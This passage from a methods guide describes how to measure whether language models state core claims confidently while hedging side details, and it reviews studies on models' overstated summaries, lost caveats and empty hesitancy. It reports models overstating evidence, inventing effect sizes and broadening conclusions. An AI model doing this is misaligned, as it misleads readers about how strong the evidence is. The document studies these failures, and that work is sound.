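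Answers about medical research should therefore meet the evidence standard, which the definition of selective hedging also uses. Intrinsic confidence is still worth recording. If the model's own answers conflict on claim 1, the fault is probably in how it expresses doubt. If they all agree, better expression alone won't help, because there is no doubt to express. Published scores such as cMFG (see section 6) measure faithfulness, so they can't replace a comparison with the evidence.

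### How well models recover published grades

Rating hundreds of claims by hand is slow, but studies from 2025 and 2026 give several reasons not to let a model do it. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, turned 8,533 Cochrane abstracts into questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "no evidence". Without seeing the abstracts, GPT-5 gave the right answer 67.8% of the time but chose the right quality of evidence, from the four GRADE levels and "missing", only 38.8% of the time. It was also much worse at recognising "no evidence" than "yes". GPT-4o produced the reference labels from the abstracts, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

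Models were better at ranking evidence than at grading it. The American Heart Association publishes a level of evidence with each of its recommendations, from A for multiple good trials down to C for limited data or expert opinion. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's average scores were 4.1 to 4.2 for level A, about 3.9 for level B and 3.6 to 3.8 for level C. The order is right, but level C scored only about half a point below level A, so anyone who read the scores as confidence ratings would think nearly every recommendation was well supported.

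Tayebi Arasteh's results look worse still. Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence for clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Six gave no usable grades, and the median accuracy of the rest was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activations got about 47% right. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about the strength of evidence that their answers don't reflect.

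The test results give reasons to doubt that conclusion. The grade was "low" for 48.5% of the test claims, so a program that always answered "low" would have been right slightly more often than the typical classifier. On a measure less sensitive to how common each grade is, the classifiers beat chance (72 against 50), but a program that looked only at the words in each claim scored 79, so the signal the classifiers detect may be little more than vocabulary.

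The labels are also a problem. Over 95% of the graded claims came from single trials, and the study graded these by ranking each trial's risk of bias against the others in the collection. The models were given only one sentence about a trial's finding, which was not enough to determine where the trial ranked. Scoring no better than chance on these labels is therefore weaker evidence against using models as graders than it first appears, although it doesn't support using them either.

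Models can misjudge the strength of evidence even when they are given the underlying studies. Polzak and colleagues gave 24 models the studies Cochrane's reviewers had used and asked 284 questions about the reviewers' conclusions. The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% right. Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence and was lowest where the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, because the models tended to choose a more definite answer. Telling them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove this tendency.

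More recent systems do their own search for studies. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested such systems on 268 Cochrane questions while blocking access to the Cochrane reviews. Their main score combines how much of an answer the review supports with how much of the review's conclusion the answer covers. The best system in the original tests scored 0.337 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, while the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95. Jung and colleagues also read 20 logs, and in 18 they found errors in how the systems combined the evidence, including overstating evidence that was "very uncertain" and inventing effect sizes. The score covers all kinds of factual error, so it doesn't measure how often the systems misstated how certain the evidence was.

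Tools built for reviewers are not ready to rate evidence on their own either. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* found that models' overall judgements of bias, which are only one input to a GRADE rating, agreed with Cochrane's judgements 57.5% or 70% of the time, depending on the version of the assessment. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, sees clear promise in such tools, including those that generate certainty ratings, but says that none is user-friendly, trustworthy or affordable enough for widespread use. A model can help find the relevant review, but a person should read the grade and decide whether it fits the claim.

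### Rating the magnesium answer

Two people should rate the evidence independently, using the unhedged wordings from section 3 and without seeing the ratings of expressed confidence. For each claim, they record the source, its date and the reason for the rating. If they disagree, the tester should keep both ratings as well as the average. The table gives the ratings for the invented answer.

| Claim | Main evidence | Rating |
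|---|---|---|
| 1. Shortens the time to fall asleep | Two small trials, low certainty | 0.35 |
| 2. Improves sleep quality | Trials with mixed results, low certainty | 0.35 |
| 3. Nuts and leafy greens are good sources | Measurements of food composition | 0.90 |
| 4. Large doses can cause diarrhoea | Known side effect, use as a laxative | 0.90 |
| 5. Plays a part in muscle function | Established physiology | 0.90 |
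| 6. Supplements are risky in kidney disease | Magnesium leaves the body mainly through the kidneys | 0.90 |

These numbers are assumed for the example. The 0.35 stands for GRADE's "low", the rating Mah and Pitre gave the evidence on time taken to fall asleep and on both sleep questionnaires they considered. The two questionnaires gave conflicting results. In a trial with 43 participants, insomnia scores fell by 2.4 points with magnesium and 0.5 with placebo, while the larger trial described in section 1 slightly favoured the placebo.

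The age of the participants in these trials could justify a lower rating, though the newer trial by Schuster and colleagues partly addresses this because its participants were 18 to 65. Sankararaman and colleagues note that some studies found better sleep but that strong evidence is limited. A rating of "low" seems fair for both claims, and a tester who prefers "very low" can repeat the calculation with 0.15.

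GRADE doesn't suit the peripheral claims. A laboratory can measure whether almonds contain magnesium, so a randomised trial isn't needed. For such claims the tester has to rely on standard references and give the same rating to everything they treat as settled. A rating of 0.90 instead of 1 allows for imprecise wording, since what counts as a "large dose" varies from person to person and the risk in claim 6 depends on how badly the kidneys are working.

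## Scoring the mismatch between confidence and evidence

With both ratings in hand, the tester can calculate each claim's *confidence gap*, which is its expressed confidence minus its evidence strength. A positive gap means that the wording overstates the evidence, and a negative gap means that it understates it. The *selective-hedging score* compares the two kinds of claim:

score = mean gap of the core claims − mean gap of the peripheral claims

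No study has yet validated this proposed measure. Claims 1 and 2, about sleep, have gaps of 0.95 − 0.35 = +0.60 each. Claims 3 to 6 have gaps of 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30 each. The mean over all six claims is (2 × 0.60 − 4 × 0.30) / 6 = 0, so on average the answer looks perfectly calibrated. Its selective-hedging score is the difference between the two groups' gaps, 0.60 − (−0.30) = 0.90.

Several of the ratings were judgement calls, so the tester should check how much they affect the score. Rating plain statements at 0.78 instead of 0.95 lowers the score to 0.73. Counting "low" evidence as 0.50 gives 0.75, and counting it as 0.15 gives 1.10. Treating claim 2 as peripheral gives 0.72. The answer looks selectively hedged in each case.

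But rewording the same six claims shows a weakness in the score. The table uses the original ratings of 0.95 for a plain statement and 0.60 for "may".

| Version of the answer | Core gap | Peripheral gap | Mean of all six gaps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.60 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| No hedges | +0.60 | +0.05 | +0.23 | 0.55 |
| "May" in every claim | +0.25 | −0.30 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
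| "May" in the sleep claims only | +0.25 | +0.05 | +0.12 | 0.20 |

The original scores worst and the fairest version scores best, as they should. The two middle versions score 0.55 even though they treat every claim alike, because the evidence for the core claims about sleep is 0.55 weaker than the evidence for the peripheral claims. The original scores 0.90 because it also states its core claims more confidently than its peripheral ones, by 0.35. Only this 0.35 difference comes from where the model put its hedges, so the tester should report it next to the score. An answer for which this difference is zero or negative isn't selectively hedged, though it may still be overconfident.

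Psychologists know this problem well. In *Beyond Difference Scores*, Visser, Pat-el and colleagues (2024) measured self-esteem in 135 people with both a questionnaire and a reaction-time test. The difference between the two measures seemed to explain depression and anxiety, but when the measures were entered separately, the questionnaire accounted for most of the association.

Even the fairest version has a core gap of +0.25, because "may" is rated 0.60 and "low" evidence is rated 0.35. This doesn't prove that "may" is too strong, since 0.35 is only one reasonable value for "low". The original answer's core gap is safer to interpret because it stays positive for any value of "low" below 0.95.

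### What faithfulness and cMFG measure

Several papers on hedging use a score called faithfulness, which Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined for an answer with *N* claims as

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ |*d*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

Here *d*ᵢ is the decisiveness, or expressed confidence, of claim *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the model's intrinsic confidence in it, estimated from repeated answers. A score of 1 means the wording of every claim matches the model's intrinsic confidence. Hedging a high-confidence claim lowers the score as much as stating a low-confidence one without a hedge.

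The same formula works with evidence strength in place of intrinsic confidence. The magnesium answer is then off by 0.60 on two claims and by 0.30 on four, an average of 0.40, so it scores 0.60. Suppose an answer on another subject makes six plain statements, each rated 0.95 for confidence and 0.55 for evidence. It is overconfident by 0.40 on every claim, so it also scores 0.60, but its selective-hedging score is 0. The two answers get the same score under the formula because it ignores the direction of each error and gives every claim equal weight.

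Counting acceptable claims instead of averaging the errors doesn't help. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that includes calculating the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within a set tolerance of the model's intrinsic confidence. If stated confidence were compared with the evidence instead, with a tolerance of 0.35, four of the six magnesium claims would pass, and the two that failed would be the ones that answer the question.

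An error in a key fact lowers the score less in longer answers. When Wanner and colleagues calculated the cumulative share of correct claims in answers with a falsified key fact, it started at around 60% and rose as later claims were counted. They also tried giving each claim less weight than the one ranked above it, but thought that claims rarely fall into such a strict order of importance.

One way to score a whole model is to average its faithfulness over many answers, a measure called MFG. Yona, Aharoni and Geva point out that MFG depends heavily on how confident the model usually is. A model that never hedges gets an MFG equal to its mean confidence, so it scores 0.80 just by being 80% confident on average.

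An alternative metric, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence, averages faithfulness within each bin, and then averages the bins equally. A model that never hedges does well only in the top bins. Its faithfulness is about 0.95 in the highest bin and 0.05 in the lowest, and averaging all ten bins gives a cMFG of 0.5.

The paper uses a cMFG of 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence, including wording with a random level of decisiveness. That is right for a model that switches at random between complete certainty and complete doubt. But a model whose decisiveness varies randomly and evenly across the whole range would score about 0.67, and one that expresses a confidence of 0.5 in everything would score 0.75, even though readers learn nothing from its hedges. A cMFG somewhat above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model hedges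 in the right places.

Empty bins are another difficulty. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* that a perfectly faithful model will score well below 1 if its confidence never falls below 0.6. For instance, if an analyst fills the six empty bins with 0.5, the model gets 0.70. Their revised measure, cMFG*, puts the same number of answers in each bin and weights each bin by the width of its confidence range. It ignores confidence levels the model never has, so the same model gets 1.

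None of this shows which claims were wrong, because the bins contain whole answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe sorting each answer by the average confidence of its claims. If we average evidence instead, the magnesium answer scores 0.72 and would share a bin with an answer whose six claims each scored 0.72.

### How little one answer can prove

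The two core claims in the magnesium answer may have the largest gaps by chance. A permutation test can show how often chance alone would produce a score at least as high. The tester keeps the six gaps fixed, labels each possible pair of claims as core in turn, and recalculates the score each time. The p-value is the share of all arrangements that score at least as high as the real one, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains.

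There are 15 ways to choose two claims out of six. The real choice gives 0.90, the eight that pair a sleep claim with one of the others give 0.23, and the remaining six give −0.45. The p-value is therefore 1/15, or about 0.067. No answer with two core claims out of six can have a lower p-value, so none can reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however misplaced its hedges are.

Longer answers allow smaller p-values, but a significant result would still apply to only one answer. Showing that a model habitually hedges selectively requires answers to many questions. The tester can then shuffle the core and peripheral marks within each answer and average the scores across answers. Two answers like this one have 15 × 15 = 225 possible arrangements, and ten have more than 500 billion, so a computer has to sample them at random.

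*Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) describes a common error at this step, which is reporting a p-value of 0 when, say, none of 9,999 random arrangements scores as high as the real one. The real arrangement counts as one of the possibilities, so the p-value is 1/10,000.

This test has the same weakness as the score. The version without hedges would also get 1/15, because its two largest gaps are also on the sleep claims. Separating the effect of centrality from that of weak evidence requires a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to a result.

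### A regression for many answers

The regression predicts how sure each claim sounds:

expressed confidence = *a* + *b*₁(*evidence* − 0.6) + *b*₂ *core* + *b*₃(*evidence* − 0.6) × *core* + question effect + model effect + error

*Core* is 1 for a core claim and 0 for a peripheral one. Subtracting 0.6, which is near the middle of the evidence ratings, makes *b*₂ easier to interpret. The question effect accounts for subjects on which every model is cautious, and the model effect for models that hedge more than others. The last column below gives values for an invented model.

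| Coefficient | What it measures | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₁ | How closely the wording of peripheral claims follows the evidence (1 means fully, 0 not at all) | 0.40 |
| *b*₂ | How much surer core claims sound than peripheral ones when both have evidence of 0.6 | 0.15 |
| *b*₃ | How much more closely core claims follow the evidence than peripheral ones do | −0.40 |

Suppose *a* is 0.75 and the question and model effects are zero. A peripheral claim gets an expressed confidence of 0.65 when its evidence is 0.35 and 0.87 when its evidence is 0.90. A core claim gets 0.90 in both cases because *b*₁ and *b*₃ cancel out. The model's expressed confidence therefore rises with the evidence for peripheral claims but stays high for core claims, which have a gap of +0.55 when the evidence is weak and 0 when it is strong.

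A model that hedges selectively should express more confidence in core claims than in peripheral ones when evidence is weak. The difference in confidence is *b*₂ + *b*₃(*evidence* − 0.6), which for the invented model is 0.25 when *evidence* is 0.35. The tester should report this sum for weak evidence, since neither coefficient gives it alone. If a model states everything with the same confidence, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are all zero, so these coefficients distinguish it from a model that hedges selectively.

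The magnesium answer alone isn't enough to make these estimates. Both of its core claims have an evidence score of 0.35 and all its peripheral claims have 0.90, so the effect of being core can't be separated from the effect of weak evidence. The question about stomach upsets helps because it makes a well-supported claim core and a claim about sleep peripheral.

Giving each answer its own effect, instead of giving one to each question and each model, would restrict the comparison to claims in the same answer, which fits the definition of selective hedging better. Letting *b*₂ and *b*₃ differ between models would show which models have the problem. The variable *core* can also take values between 0 and 1. Jafari and colleagues convert each 1-to-5 rating of relevance or salience to this scale by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, then take a weighted sum of the two. With equal weights, a claim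 rated 5 for relevance and 3 for salience would get 0.75.

### Resampling whole answers

Claims from the same answer share a subject and a tone, and often a rater, so 600 claims from 100 answers contain less information than 600 unrelated claims. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors that account for such grouping with ones that treat every question as independent. The correct standard error was about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and almost twice as large on a maths test that repeats each question in many languages.

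A bootstrap can account for this. The tester draws whole answers at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then fits the regression again. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates for each coefficient form its 95% confidence interval. If the model answered each question several times, or several models answered it, the tester should draw whole questions with all their answers. Drawing single claims would break up the groups and make the intervals too narrow.

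Asking each question several times is still useful, because a single answer may be atypical. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for analysing model evaluations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. But extra answers have diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. A tester with a fixed budget will usually learn more from new questions.

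The sample size for the average selective-hedging score is the number of questions, however many claims the answers contain. If scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 independent questions give a 95% interval of about ±0.10 around the average. With 20 questions, the interval would be more than twice as wide and less reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula for error bars when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. Bootstrapping doesn't fix this, because 20 questions may not represent the rest.

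### What can look like selective hedging

A model may state its core claims more firmly because they are better supported. In the answer about stomach upsets, the claim about diarrhoea has a gap of +0.05 and the hedged claim about sleep has a gap of +0.25, for a score of −0.20. The answer therefore doesn't count as selective hedging once the evidence ratings are taken into account.

Controlling for a variable fully removes its influence only if the variable is measured accurately. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature makes the link between them disappear. They then simulated people's ratings of how hot each day felt, with only 40% of the variation in the ratings reflecting real differences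 in temperature. Controlling for these ratings left a significant link between ice cream sales and deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

Evidence ratings contain measurement error, which can bias the estimated effect of centrality. Suppose a model's wording follows the evidence perfectly, and its core claims have evidence 0.20 stronger than its peripheral claims on average. If only 60% of the variation in the ratings within each group is real, the regression will correct for only 60% of that difference. The remaining 0.08 will show up as an effect of centrality, so a well-calibrated model will seem to hedge its core claims less than peripheral claims with equally strong evidence. If core claims have weaker evidence on average, the bias runs the other way and can hide real selective hedging.

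More data makes the false result more likely, because a larger sample can detect a smaller leftover effect. With 3,000 observations and moderate correlations, Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false-positive rate of 16% when 80% of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences, and 48% when only 40% did, instead of the intended 5%. They recommend statistical models that estimate and allow for measurement error. A tester can more simply remove the false effect by pairing questions so that the same claims are central in one answer and peripheral in another, which makes centrality and evidence uncorrelated.

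Errors in the ratings of expressed confidence do less damage. Random errors widen the intervals without creating an effect. The errors can still be large. The model judge that Gani and colleagues chose had a correlation of 0.88 with survey values for hedges in short answers, but only 0.63 with people's ratings of longer texts. If a judge rated claims as more confident because they sounded like the main point, the errors would not be random, which is another reason to hide the question from whoever rates the wording.

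The scale's upper limit causes a different problem. Suppose a model makes every core claim sound 0.30 surer than it would as a peripheral claim. A weakly supported claim rises from 0.50 to 0.80. A well-supported one should rise from 0.85 to 1.15, but a plain statement can score only 0.95, so the measured rise is 0.10. The regression would then give a negative *b*₃, making it look as if the model had added more confidence to its weakly supported core claims than to its well-supported ones.

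Medical researchers have had the same problem. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* simulated surgery that improved well-being equally in patients of different weights. The groups started at different levels, and an artificial upper limit held down the scores of patients who were already near the top. As a result, standard methods gave biased comparisons between the groups.

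A Tobit model treats a score at the limit as "at least this high" instead of an exact value. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) extends the method to regressions with interactions like *b*₃. The Tobit model assumes that a true value lies beyond the limit, which is debatable for a plain statement that got 0.95 by rule. The tester can also record each claim as hedged or not and model the probability of a hedge. If both methods show that core claims with weak evidence are hedged less than similar peripheral claims, the ceiling is unlikely to be the cause.

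Needless hedges on details can also produce a high score on their own. Eikema and colleagues asked OLMo2 13B, an open model, who directed the film *Anything Else* and told it to express its uncertainty. It named Woody Allen without hedging, then added, "though I'm uncertain if he was the sole director". That looks just like selective hedging, with a firm main claim and a doubtful side point.

But Allen did direct the film alone. If the evidence for both claims is rated 0.95, and the confidence of the wording is rated 0.95 for the main claim and 0.45 for the side point, the core gap is 0, the peripheral gap is −0.50 and the score is 0.50. The answer's only fault is an unnecessary hedge on the side point. So a positive score should count as selective hedging only if the core gap is also positive. Over many answers, the lower end of the confidence interval for the average core gap should be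 above zero, and it should stay there when the tester tries other reasonable values for the evidence levels.

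## What published measurements show about where models hedge

Testers have no published selective-hedging scores to compare their results with. Researchers have measured only parts of the pattern, usually for other purposes. The closest studies measure how often models broaden a research paper's conclusion, how often they write caveats that give no reason for doubt, and how well their wording matches their own confidence.

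### Conclusions that grow broader in summaries

The main finding of a paper is a core claim in almost any summary of it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether ten models preserve the scope of such findings. The models wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in these summaries. If a trial reports that "participants who took magnesium fell asleep sooner", a summary could put this in the present tense, as if the result held beyond the trial. It could drop the participants and make a general statement, called a *generic*, such as "magnesium helps with sleep". It could also turn the result into advice, such as "poor sleepers should take magnesium".

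Across all ten models, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts, but the models differed a great deal. When ChatGPT-4o was simply asked to summarise 100 medical abstracts, 65 of its summaries had a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the abstracts. Asking it to avoid inaccuracies raised the count to 80. Summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

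For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch. The models' summaries were broader than the experts', with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), while the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. This does not mean that broad conclusions were 4.85 times as common, because an odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages. For ChatGPT-4o's medical abstracts, 65% is a little over three times 20%, but the odds ratio is 7.4.

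The 4.85 figure also combines results from very different models. It comes from 600 summaries by DeepSeek and GPT-4 family models. Compared with the experts, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include Claude. A different mix of models would have given a different average, so 4.85 is a poor guide to how any other model will behave.

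A broader claim needs more evidence, even when it is stated with the same confidence. "In two small trials, older adults who took magnesium fell asleep sooner" only reports what happened, so its evidence could reasonably be rated 0.90. The evidence for claim 1 of the magnesium answer, that magnesium shortens the time it takes to fall asleep, was rated 0.35. Both statements are unhedged and have an expressed confidence of 0.95, so the confidence gap is +0.05 for the narrower one and +0.60 for the broader one. A tester who looks only for missing hedges would overlook this kind of overstatement.

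Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original texts but did not judge whether the evidence justified a broader conclusion, as it may have in some cases. They also coded only the claims about results, so the experiment can't show whether the same summaries hedged minor details.

The newest models in that experiment date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with later ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) provides indirect evidence about one later model, ChatGPT-5, which preferred generics for reporting science, whereas the people in the study clearly disliked them. Models also rated scientific conclusions higher than laypeople and experts did, which the paper suggests as a possible reason for the generics in earlier models' summaries. But a model's stated preference may not match what it writes when asked for a summary.

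*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a similar fault in direct answers. Staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked responses to 22 questions by hand. Many of the answers were accurate. But on questions where the rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several models gave one broad answer without the necessary caveats, as if one nation's rules applied everywhere. The missing caveat belongs to the core claim, because the person asking wants to know which rules apply to them.

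### When the source is already too confident

As section 5 noted, a model's source may already be too confident, and this may be true of abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The model rated how strongly each article claimed its main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions, on a scale from 1 to 10.

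In six of the eight journals, the average rating was lowest for the discussion. The exceptions were the humanities and social sciences journals, where the three sections got similar ratings. In the healthcare journal, the strongest claims were in the abstract.

These ratings come from one model, which read each article as a whole and rated all three sections in the same reply. If the model associates discussion sections with caution, it might have rated them lower regardless of their content. The study deliberately used no human raters, because it examined how a language model would interpret the text. It therefore shows how a model interprets claims about results, but only suggests how a model that had seen just the abstracts would write about those results.

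If abstracts overstate results, the figures for summaries of abstracts are probably too low. Peters and Chin-Yee used the abstract as the standard of accuracy, so a summary that repeated an abstract's overconfident claim would have counted as faithful.

### What happens to hedges when models pass text along

A model's output often becomes another model's input, as when one model summarizes a news story and another rewrites it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied this with a version of the telephone game in *Lost Before Translation*. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then got the result with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran each chain 100 times.

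One experiment began with a 195-word news story about renovating libraries and tracked 26 of its details through chains of successive versions. By the end, the text had shrunk to about 50 words, and fewer than nine details remained on average. The city's name survived in every chain, but half the hedges were gone after one step.

Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that tentative claims can therefore become flat ones by the end of a chain. But their count of hedges includes only two phrases, that the budget was "likely to increase" and that the mayor "acknowledged concerns". The second is not a hedge in the sense used here, because it doesn't make the reader less sure of anything. A hedge can also disappear because the model left out the whole claim, in which case the text hasn't overstated it.

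In their second experiment, repeated retelling brought texts to a similar level of certainty instead of always making them more certain. The experiment used ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but wording that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The most assertive versions lost more certainty than the most tentative ones gained.

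The researchers interpret 4.4 as a default level of confidence that appears however certain the source sounded. The experiment can't show whether that default depends on the evidence. All ten versions contained the same facts, so a perfectly calibrated model would also have brought them to the same level. Texts with equally confident wording but different evidence would be a better test. Even if the model has a fixed default, giving every claim the same moderate confidence would be closer to hedging everything than to selective hedging.

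A third experiment shows that a caveat can disappear even when it is central to the text. The original presented several views on data privacy and concluded that every approach has trade-offs. After 100 steps, only 59% of the texts still included this point. Across the experiments, people nevertheless found text that had gone through the chains more credible and polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer of the facts.

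### Caveats that give no reason for doubt

The evidence so far concerns claims that lose their limits or caveats, but an answer with selective hedging also has caveats where it doesn't need them. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, looked for *performed hesitancy*, meaning caveats that sound thoughtful but tell the reader nothing, such as calling a subject "deeply nuanced" or writing "It depends on how one defines causation" without defining it. Bakhshi contrasts these with *genuine* markers, such as "probably" or "judging by the biopsy results", which indicate a degree of commitment or point to evidence.

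The study compared 75 texts by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by language models, all arguing for a position on subjects such as philosophy, psychology and technology policy. The human texts date from before November 2022, to exclude writing a chatbot might have helped with. The models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the main results, and its third row is calculated from the averages in the first two.

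| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Performed markers as a share of both kinds | 17% | 24% | 32% |
| Texts that end by leaving the question open | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

The models' texts had a performed marker about every nine sentences, compared with about every eighteen in the experts' texts. The two human groups hardly differed, so the models' higher rate probably isn't just a sign of lacking expertise. Still, the models used about twice as many genuine markers as performed ones, so most of their apparent caution was not empty by Bakhshi's definition.

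The separate rates in the table are better for comparing another model with these results than the paper's ratio of genuine to performed markers. The ratio's formula adds 1 to the number of performed markers per sentence, and that 1 is much larger than the actual numbers. Experts get a ratio of 0.267, although they used five times as many genuine markers as performed ones. The genuine markers also include words such as "certainly" and "clearly", so their rate doesn't measure how much a text hedges.

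Eighteen of the 75 model texts ended by leaving the question open, compared with two of the expert texts. Bakhshi suspects that models have learned phrases such as "remains an open question" as a stylistic habit. That may be right, but the study did not check which questions were actually open. If a question was open, an unresolved ending would be better calibrated than a firm conclusion.

Two larger problems are that a language model did the labelling, without a formal test of its reliability against human coders, and that the models' prompt included an instruction to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which the human authors did not receive. Bakhshi argues that this instruction probably reduced performed hesitancy, so ordinary model output would contain even more of it. But the instruction could also have increased performed hesitancy, because a model told to address uncertainty in a philosophical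 essay may well produce sentences about how nuanced the subject is. Running the same prompts without the instruction would show which effect it had.

Bakhshi found no significant differences between the four models and concluded that performed hesitancy is typical of language models. But the study used only 12 to 31 texts from each model, so it could have missed small or moderate differences.

Bakhshi counted hedges over whole texts and reports no figures by role in the argument, so the study doesn't show whether models hedge their conclusions less than the surrounding material. However, software divided each text into passages and labelled them by role, using categories adapted from Toulmin, such as claims and the grounds for them. Someone with the labelled texts could match each sentence to its passage and compare hedging across roles.

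Another of the paper's measures, *premature closure*, comes closer to capturing an overstated core claim. It means stating a conclusion before the argument justifies one. In Bakhshi's example, the writer acknowledges that certain questions are complex and then says "it is clear that" one answer is correct, which looks very much like selective hedging. On this measure, the models' texts did not differ significantly from either group of human texts.

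### How closely wording follows the model's own confidence

Other researchers have compared models' wording with their intrinsic confidence, mostly using cMFG, the score explained in section 6. In their 2026 paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues say leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, and they describe the match as weak. Liu and colleagues report scores for individual models on the revised measure, cMFG*. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.70 over ten sets of questions, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. GPT-5's scores on individual sets ranged from 0.50 to 0.77.

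These scores are low. A model can get 0.75 on cMFG by expressing the same middling confidence in everything (section 6). The same is true of cMFG* if the model's intrinsic confidence covers the whole scale. All three models were also given a prompt designed to improve the match, so they may do worse in ordinary use.

A model's choice of hedge doesn't reveal much about its confidence either. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, covered in section 4, also measured how much a model's average confidence varied from one hedge to another. Within a typical set of questions, the standard deviation of these averages was 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini's mean were 0.8, its standard deviation would be about 0.06. The models' confidence in individual sentences generally varied across most of the scale, so there were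 real differences that the hedges could have reflected.

Selective hedging could lower these scores, but so could hedging at random or not hedging at all. As noted in sections 5 and 6, cMFG neither shows which claims lowered a score nor compares those claims with the evidence.

### Whether reasoning models hedge their steps faithfully

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, often with remarks such as "wait, let me check". Readers may take these remarks as signs of real doubt. Gani and colleagues tested whether they are, using seven open models, some trained to reason and some not, on problems in subjects such as mathematics, science and law. They estimated the confidence behind each step in three ways. Two used the model's internal calculations, and the third had the model continue from the same point ten times and counted how often the continuations agreed with the original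 step.

For the two reasoning models with the fullest results, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, the average cMFG* was between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on which of three methods the researchers used to estimate confidence. Across single steps, the rank correlation between how sure the wording sounded and the model's estimated confidence was only 0.16, 0.21 or 0.45, depending on the method. The three methods also gave different results for the same text, so relying on just one is risky.

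Scores of 0.66 to 0.78 aren't comparable with the 0.5 to 0.7 for ordinary answers, because the cMFG* of a model that never hedges depends on its confidence range. Such a model scores roughly the midpoint of that range, which is 0.5 if its confidence runs from 0 to 1. The average confidence of a whole chain of reasoning varies much less. If it runs from 0.6 to 0.9, a model that never hedges scores about 0.75.

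Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained further on two million examples of step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the change on AIME (olympiad mathematics problems) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). Confidence here is the estimate based mainly on the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes as it writes.

| Model and questions | Expressed confidence | Intrinsic confidence | cMFG* |
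|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

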